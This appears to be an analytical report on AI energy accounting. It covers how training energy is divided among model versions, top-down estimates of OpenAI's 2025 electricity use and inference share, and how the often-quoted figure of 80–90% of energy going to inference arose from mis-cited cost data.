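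A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day consumes about 17 MWh of food energy in 20 years, so Grok 4's 310 GWh equals the food energy of about 18,000 people up to the age of 20. If one of them then answered 50 questions a day for 40 years, the food energy from those first 20 years would come to 23 Wh per answer, compared with 1.5 Wh for the 310 GWh model. Averaged over all answers, the comparison favours AI, although food energy and electricity are not really interchangeable.

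Comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy used to raise a person fails on a marginal basis. Parents don't raise children to have questions answered, and people go on eating whether or not a chatbot does some of their work, so training a model adds to the energy people already use. The comparison would work only if AI led to fewer people, which nobody in this debate is proposing.

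Altman then extended the point to the hundred billion people who have ever lived, whose evolution and learning made each of us possible. Gizmodo agreed that humanity used a lot of energy to get here, but objected to comparing a young industry and its products with all of civilisation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates also criticised the remarks. Masley's rule about boundaries raises another problem. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if we count human history in a person's energy use, we should count it in a model's too. Including it on both sides doesn't help us work out which uses more.

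### When one model grows out of another

This report has so far treated each model as having its own separate training run, but developers make many new models by training an existing one further, which is called continued training. Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public research institutions, is one of the few with published energy figures for both the original and the continued training.

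*Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the first version's larger model, with 70 billion parameters, from scratch took about 5 GWh, assuming 4,096 chips running for 90 days at 560 W each. For version 1.5, the team continued training that model and a smaller one with 8 billion parameters, and added the ability to understand images and sound. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts this work at roughly 2 million chip-hours, or 1.1 GWh at the same 560 W.

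The continued training seems to have used about a third as much energy as the main run, based on recorded chip-hours. It used 1.1 GWh, and the main run's roughly 6 million chip-hours come to 3.4 GWh. Comparing the 1.1 GWh with the main run's 5 GWh estimate gives 22%, but that estimate is for a planned 90-day schedule that allows for interruptions. None of these figures includes cooling.

The 1.1 GWh also leaves out post-training, experiments, evaluation and idle time. Xu and colleagues report that the whole 1.5 project received 9 million chip-hours, which they convert to about 5 GWh. So even when continued training saves most of the energy of a new final run, the whole project can use as much energy as the original run did. The round figures of 5 and 1.1 GWh are good enough to compare ways of dividing the energy between the versions.

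| Treatment of the original 5 GWh | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign it all to the first version | 5.0 GWh | 1.1 GWh | 6.1 GWh |
| Assign it in full to both versions | 5.0 GWh | 6.1 GWh | 11.1 GWh |
| Split it by use, if use is equal | 2.5 GWh | 3.6 GWh | 6.1 GWh |

Assigning all the original training energy to the first version is simple, and the figures never need revising. It also usefully shows how much energy the decision to make version 1.5 added. But it makes the successor look very efficient and its predecessor wasteful, particularly if the predecessor had a short life. A developer could release a model for a few weeks, replace it with a slightly improved one, and advertise the second model's low training energy.

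Assigning the 5 GWh to both versions shows how much energy it would take to build version 1.5 from nothing, which is useful, for instance, when comparing it with a competitor's model that was trained from scratch. But the two versions' figures must not be added together, because the sum of 11.1 GWh includes the original run twice and is therefore 5 GWh more than the training runs used. The error grows with a longer series of models, and with ten successors the original run would be counted eleven times.

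Splitting by use avoids both problems. Each version gets its own training plus part of the original run:

version's part of the original run = original energy × version's requests ÷ requests to all versions

If version 1.5 served nine requests for every one that went to version 1.0, the totals would be 0.5 GWh for version 1.0 and 5.6 GWh for version 1.5. Every request gets the same share of the original run's energy, whichever version answers it, so a user's figure doesn't jump when the developer changes the default model. This is the best of the three methods for calculating energy per answer.

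The drawback of dividing training energy by use is that the figures keep changing. Before version 1.5 came out, all 5 GWh counted toward version 1.0. If the two versions are used equally, version 1.0's share falls to 2.5 GWh, and a third version would lower it again. A published figure therefore needs a date and a list of the versions that share the original run. It also needs request counts, which hardly any developers publish. Anyone can download Apertus, so nobody has a full count of its requests.

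How training energy is divided between versions greatly affects the crossover point. For Apertus 1.5, inference energy has to reach 1.1 GWh if the original training run counts only toward version 1.0, and 6.1 GWh if both runs count in full. At the same energy per request, the higher figure takes 5.5 times as many requests. A model may seem to reach the crossover quickly only because its developer assigned most of the training energy to an older model.

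Continued training also reduces how much short model lives add to a developer's total training energy. Training eight models from scratch in two years, at 310 GWh each, takes 2,480 GWh. If only the first is trained from scratch and the other seven each need 22% to 33% as much energy, the total is about 790 to 1,030 GWh. Average power over the two years falls from 142 MW to between 45 and 59 MW. The percentages come from Apertus, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so they may not apply to those models. The calculation also leaves out experiments.

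Fernandez and colleagues suggest using life cycle assessment to find out when continued training is more efficient than starting again. They point out that continued training may extend a model's usefulness and delay a full retraining. The comparison must also include the energy used to answer requests, because a model trained from scratch may use less per answer. A new 310 GWh run uses 242 GWh more than a continued run of 68 GWh. If the new model saved 0.2 Wh per request and handled a billion requests a day, it would take about 1,200 days to offset that difference, and few models now stay in heavy use for nearly that long.

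### Shared bases and small models that learn from large ones

Several models can also share a base from the start. For example, the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model share a base that took 1,515 MWh to train. Neither version came first in a way that matters here, so assigning all of that energy to one of them would be arbitrary. If Instruct answered 90% of the requests, dividing the base's energy by use would assign 1,369 MWh to Instruct and 250 MWh to Think, including each version's own post-training.

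Dividing training energy gets harder when other companies build on an open model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model using a few hundred kilowatt-hours can truthfully report a tiny training figure, even though its product depends on the original training run. It should at least name the base model and report the original run's energy next to its own, so that readers can see what the small figure leaves out.

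A small model trained on a larger model's output contains none of the larger model's parameters. The energy used to generate the training data clearly belongs to the small model's development, but it is unclear whether the energy used to train the large model should also count. Epoch AI raises this question about training compute but doesn't answer it.

Training energy can be divided by use here too, counting tokens instead of requests. Suppose the 310 GWh model writes 430 tokens per answer on average, so its 201 billion answers contain about 86 trillion tokens. If it also writes 1 trillion tokens to train a small model, the small model's share is 1/87 of the 310 GWh, or 3.6 GWh. Counting the full 310 GWh toward the small model would greatly overstate its training energy, because the large model wrote most of its tokens for the public, while counting none of it would understate that energy.

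How much of the 310 GWh to assign to the small models depends on what else the large model was used for. If its developer never releases it and uses it only to produce training data, all of that energy should be assigned to the small models and counted in their energy per answer.

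## Checking the result against company totals and published percentages

Estimates for single requests and training runs should add up to roughly a company's total electricity use. OpenAI is the best company for this check because it has published its power capacity for three years. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Friar doesn't say whether these are averages or year-end figures, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart that labels the same numbers "ending GW", so they are almost certainly year-end.

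### From gigawatts to a year's electricity

OpenAI's capacity more than tripled during 2025, so the December figure is far above the average for the year. If capacity grew by the same percentage every month, the average is:

average power = (end − start) ÷ natural logarithm of (end ÷ start)

= (1.9 GW − 0.6 GW) ÷ 1.153

= 1.13 GW

The energy used over the year then follows from the hours and a load factor:

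1.13 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.75 = 7.4 TWh

The 0.75 is an assumption taken from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Multiplying the year-end capacity by 8,760 hours gives 16.6 TWh, more than twice as much. That calculation assumes OpenAI had all its December capacity on 1 January and ran every chip at full power all year.

The same difference affects comparisons with homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that 1.9 GW could power about 1.5 million American homes, which is a fair comparison for a given moment in December. But the 7.4 TWh that OpenAI used over the year would supply only about 700,000 homes for a year.

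| Assumption | OpenAI's energy in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Steady percentage growth, load factor of 0.75 | 7.4 TWh |
| Growth in a straight line | 8.2 TWh |
| All the new capacity opens on 1 October | 6.1 TWh |
| Half the capacity runs inference, at a load factor of 0.53 | 6.3 TWh |
| The 1.9 GW excludes cooling, and PUE is 1.2 | 8.9 TWh |
| The 1.9 GW is an average for the year | 12.5 TWh |

Steady percentage growth is a reasonable guess because capacity also tripled in 2024, although data centres add capacity in large blocks rather than gradually. The load factor of 0.53 comes from the simulated inference site in Colorado, with 60% of its servers busy. The total stays between 6 and 9 TWh under most of these choices.

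Global figures fit this range. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, puts the electricity use of all AI workloads in 2025 at about 93 TWh, citing the research firm Gartner. OpenAI's 7.4 TWh would be 8% of that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, so 8% of the year's energy is about what we would expect.

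The total for 2026 will be much larger. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If those forecasts are right, the same method gives 21 to 23 TWh for 2026.

### How inference can be both half and nine tenths

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. An even split of 7.4 TWh is 3.7 TWh each. In 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending. If the same was true of its R&D energy in 2025, the year looks like this:

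| Use | Energy |
|---|---|
| Inference | 3.7 TWh |
| Experiments and other development | 3.3 TWh |
| Final training runs | 0.4 TWh |

Inference's share then depends on what we compare it with:

share of all energy = 3.7 ÷ 7.4 = 50%

share of inference and final runs = 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 0.37) = 91%

One writer can therefore put inference at half of OpenAI's energy use and another at nine tenths for the same year, and both can be right. Each figure covers all of OpenAI's models combined.

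The 91% also depends on the assumption about final runs. If final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D, as Epoch AI estimated for MiniMax, the 91% would fall to 82%. An error in the 7.4 TWh would not change either percentage if it affected inference and R&D by the same proportion. If only the inference chips ran at the lower load factor of 0.53, inference would be 41% of all energy and 88% of inference plus final runs.

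OpenAI's capacity figures presumably leave out the servers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, and 50% at most. All of that is inference, so inference's share of total energy would rise from 50% to 60%, or to 67% at the upper limit.

Training and inference may also have used different amounts of energy even if they used equal compute, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, while its power capacity grew 9.5-fold. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. If the cheaper chips are older ones, an even split of compute would mean that inference used more than half of the energy. Epoch AI also doesn't specify the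 "reported figures" behind its 2025 split, and it based its 2024 split on spending.

Running inference on older chips would raise its share of energy, but only to a limited extent. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 1,550 W of power capacity for each H100's worth of computing power, while the computing power it added in 2025 needed only about 960 W. If compute were split evenly, with all inference on the older chips and all R&D on the newer ones, inference would use 62% of the energy. OpenAI didn't have enough older chips to run half its compute on them, so the true effect was probably smaller.

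### Four watt-hours per message

Dividing OpenAI's inference energy by ChatGPT's reported traffic gives a very different figure from the usual estimates for a request:

3.7 TWh ÷ (2.5 billion requests × 365 days) = 4.1 Wh

Common estimates for an ordinary ChatGPT request are about 0.3 Wh, less than a tenth of this. The traffic figure probably doesn't explain the gap. Aczel and colleagues report about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in mid-2025, or 2.6 billion a day, and a mid-year figure should be fairly close to the year's average.

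Aczel and colleagues also make a bottom-up estimate. They multiply 2.5 billion requests a day by 0.42 Wh per request and get 383 GWh a year, about a tenth of the 3.7 TWh total.

| Possible reason | Possible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is higher than the median, and networks and spare servers use energy too | Raises 0.31 Wh to 0.73 Wh | Good, from a simulation based on benchmarks |
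| A tenth of requests are long | Raises 0.73 Wh to 1.7 Wh | Fair, but the share of long requests comes from another service |
| Outside developers and coding agents send requests that the 2.5 billion leaves out | Could be large | Good that it happens, none on how much |
| People make images and videos | Probably a few per cent of the total | Measurements of open models, but no counts from OpenAI |
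| Chips stand idle or wait for work | Could lower 4.1 Wh to about 2.9 Wh | Some that it happens, none on how much |
| OpenAI used less than half its compute for inference | A 40% share lowers 4.1 Wh to 3.2 Wh | None |

The evidence is strongest for the mean and the long requests. With Oviedo and colleagues' estimates for both, ChatGPT's traffic would need about 1.6 TWh a year, which leaves a little over 2 TWh unexplained.

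Requests from outside developers must explain some of that gap, since Friar describes a large business selling pay-per-use access to OpenAI's models. At 150 Wh per instruction, coding agents would need to handle about 39 million instructions a day to explain the whole gap. That seems high for 2025, when such agents were still new to most programmers, so they are unlikely to explain all of it.

Images and videos probably matter less. Aczel and colleagues give 2.9 Wh for a typical image and more than 415 Wh for a long, high-resolution video from a large model. If people made 100 million images and a million of those videos every day, generating them would use about 260 GWh a year, or 7% of OpenAI's inference energy.

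Idle capacity is harder to judge. Friar writes that "at times, capacity leads usage", which means OpenAI sometimes pays for computing it doesn't yet need. At Google, idle machines accounted for less than a tenth of the energy that Elsworth and colleagues measured. But OpenAI was tripling its capacity every year, and it may have had more chips waiting for software, customers or repairs.

Requests from Microsoft's cloud customers can't explain the gap, because ChatGPT's traffic figures exclude them and OpenAI's capacity figures presumably exclude the servers that handle them.

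The 4.1 Wh figure is therefore a poor estimate of the energy used by a single ChatGPT message, because it also includes all the energy used for outside developers, agents, images, videos and idle chips.

### What this does to the crossover point

At the top-down figure of 4.1 Wh per request, inference for a model with a billion requests a day would use as much energy as a 310 GWh training run in 76 days, compared with 182 days at 1.7 Wh and 443 days at 0.7 Wh. Even a model replaced after three months could then use more energy for inference than for training.

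A calculation that doesn't count requests avoids the problem of what belongs in the 4.1 Wh. It starts from the company's inference energy and the share that one model handled:

model's inference energy = company's yearly inference energy × model's share × days ÷ 365

At their average rate for 2025, OpenAI's models together used about 910 GWh for inference in 90 days. A model that handled a third of that inference would use about 300 GWh, nearly as much as the 310 GWh training run. A model that handled a tenth would use 91 GWh.

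This makes it less certain that short-lived models fail to reach the crossover. A company's main model may well do more than a third of the company's inference, particularly if agents use it. But the top-down figure includes electricity for idle chips, images and videos, some of which have nothing to do with the main language model. OpenAI has not published the energy used by its 2025 training runs, and the 310 GWh figure is for xAI's Grok 4. For a model used mainly for chat, 0.7 to 1.7 Wh is still the more sensible range.

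### Google's 60% and Meta's 70%

The best-known company figures for inference's share come from two 2022 papers. Both cover a period before ChatGPT, when these companies used AI mostly to rank search results, choose advertisements, translate text and recommend posts.

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) estimated the energy used by all of Google's machine learning during one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. In all three years, inference used about three fifths of the energy and training used the rest.

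Google's figure is unusually good evidence because it covers energy use, including cooling. The researchers could tell training from inference on Google's AI chips, and they counted the attached servers and network equipment. Some inference ran on ordinary processors, so they estimated its energy from how often the processors used certain software libraries. They acknowledge that this estimate is probably too high because other programs use some of the same libraries, so the true share for inference may have been slightly below 60%.

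The training side includes research, development and testing, so the 60% is comparable with OpenAI's 50%, which also counts all R&D, but not with the 91%.

The same paper reports that machine learning did 70% to 80% of Google's floating-point operations but used only 10% to 15% of the company's energy, so a share of compute can't substitute for a share of energy. The shares differ because specialised chips do far more calculations per watt-hour than ordinary processors, and much of Google's other work involves few floating-point operations.

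Patterson and colleagues were also writing about much smaller training runs. They put the energy used to train GPT-3 at 1.3 GWh, or about 0.012% of Microsoft's energy use in 2020. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 310 GWh, about 240 times as much. They expected the carbon footprint of training to shrink over the decade if everyone adopted efficient chips, models and data centres, but the growth of the largest runs has since outpaced those savings.

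*Sustainable AI*, by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, roughly splits Meta's AI power capacity into 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. These are shares of power capacity, not energy. Leaving out experimentation would raise inference's share to 78%.

Inference's share of capacity differs from its share of energy if training and inference have different load factors. If Meta's training and experiments ran at a load factor of 0.75 and its inference at 0.53, inference would have used 62% of the energy, almost the same as at Google. These load factors come from newer chips and a different kind of AI, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, the example shows that the two companies need not be very different, even though inference accounts for 70% of capacity at Meta and 60% of energy at Google.

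### How "up to 90% of the costs" became a share of energy

The United Nations University is the most prominent source to repeat the figure of 80% to 90%. Aczel and colleagues write that inference accounts for that share of "total energy use". They cite *How Hungry is AI?*, which gives "up to 90%" of a model's lifecycle energy as a recent estimate. That paper cites two other sources for the estimate and did not measure the split itself.

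One of those sources is CodeCarbon, a program for tracking the emissions of computing. The other is *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021). The 2021 version puts inference at "up to 90% of the costs" and attributes the estimate to a 2020 source. This chain of references therefore leads to a figure for financial cost from two years before ChatGPT's release.

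As writers repeated the claim, costs became energy, the maximum of 90% became a range, and the share for one deployed system became a share for all AI. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the report, describes the 80% to 90% as a share of total AI energy use in one place and as a share of a single model's energy in another.

The lower end of the range probably came from somewhere else. An environmental brief from Bowdoin College cites MIT Technology Review for a figure of 80% to 90%, but that figure is a share of AI computing power. Aczel and colleagues list an MIT Technology Review article on AI's energy use among their references, so they may have taken the range from there and cited the wrong source.

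| Published share for inference | What it describes | Period | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 60% | Energy, partly estimated | One week each April, 2019 to 2021 | All of Google's machine learning |
| Meta, 70% | Power capacity | Before ChatGPT | All of Meta's AI |
| Desislavov and colleagues, up to 90% | Cost | 2020 or earlier | Deployed systems in general |
| Bowdoin College, 80% to 90% | Computing power | Recent, no year given | All AI |
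| Aczel and colleagues, 80% to 90% | Energy, but with no measurement behind it | No year given | All AI |

The percentage could be right even though its source is poor. We can get it from the report's own figures by comparing one year of ChatGPT requests with one training run. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's requests use 383 GWh a year and that training GPT-4 took 50 to 70 GWh, so inference is 85% to 88% of the total. If training takes 100 GWh, as they project for a model like GPT-5, inference is 79%.

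The 80% to 90% figure is much harder to defend as a share of all AI energy. It would leave only 9 to 19 TWh for training and development out of the 93 TWh that AI used worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates give OpenAI 28% of the combined computing power of five leading developers. The other four are Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. If all five used energy in proportion to their computing power, and half of that energy went to R&D, their R&D alone would have used about 13 TWh.

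That is more than would be left for the entire world if inference had a 90% share, and most of what would be left if it had an 80% share. This check can't rule out 80%, because Google and Meta may have a different split from OpenAI, and Gartner may draw the boundary of AI differently from Epoch AI. But nobody has published a measurement that supports 80%, and Epoch AI estimated that inference's share for the industry in 2025 was only a third.

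Fernandez and colleagues point out that energy figures are comparable only if they cover the same service and use the same boundaries. For inference's share of energy use, the most important boundary is usually what counts as training.

### Anthropic's bill for computing

Anthropic is the other large developer with a published estimate of the split for 2025, though in dollars. Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.7 billion for inference, so inference is 40% of the total.

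The inference amount is less reliable than the training amount. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion for inference from the same article, which gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The other 60% of revenue is the cost of providing the service, and Epoch AI treats all of it as inference. Such costs often include other items, such as customer support and payment fees, so $2.7 billion may be too high. Both amounts also come from projections that Anthropic made near the end of the year.

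Epoch AI also gives figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, taken from their stock market filings. The last column below assumes final training runs took 10% of R&D computing at Anthropic, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference | Inference's share | Share if only final runs count as training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | 87% |
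| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 54% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 29% |

Z.ai spent less on inference than on final training runs alone. The percentages for OpenAI and Anthropic therefore don't apply to every developer, and a company with few customers can spend most of its computing budget on training under either definition. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax may leave out the use of their open-weight models on other companies' servers. That use costs the developer nothing but still consumes electricity.

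### Why dollars are a weak substitute for watt-hours

The price of computing can change even when the electricity it uses does not. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight. It also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. If Anthropic uses those expensive chips mainly for inference, inference's share of the company's spending will rise by more than inference's share of its energy use.

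OpenAI's figures show that spending and energy use can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing costs at $6.8 billion in 2024, and press reports put its cloud spending at $16 billion in 2025. The capacity method gives 2.4 TWh for 2024 and 7.4 TWh for 2025. Spending grew 2.4-fold while energy grew about 3.1-fold, so the cost per kilowatt-hour of computing fell from about $2.80 to $2.20. Most of that cost is for chips and buildings, since electricity costs only a few cents per kilowatt-hour.

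The capacity figures also cast doubt on energy estimates based on spending. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D spending in 2024 converts to between 2.1 and 4.3 TWh, but its capacity implies only about 2.4 TWh for R&D and inference together. Either OpenAI paid more per chip-hour than the middle of that range, or it paid for many hours in which the chips did little work.

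For Anthropic, the two methods disagree by a similar amount. Its $6.8 billion in cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. In an internal memo cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of the year, or 74% of OpenAI's. This is a competitor's estimate, and Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply towards the end of the year.

At OpenAI's average cost per kilowatt-hour, Anthropic's spending would correspond to about 3.1 TWh. If Anthropic's capacity instead tripled over the year to 1.4 GW, the capacity method gives 5.6 TWh.

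The 40% figure for inference has the same weakness. If inference used 50% more electricity per dollar than R&D, because it ran on older and cheaper chips, it would account for 50% of Anthropic's energy. If R&D used 50% more per dollar instead, inference would account for 31%.
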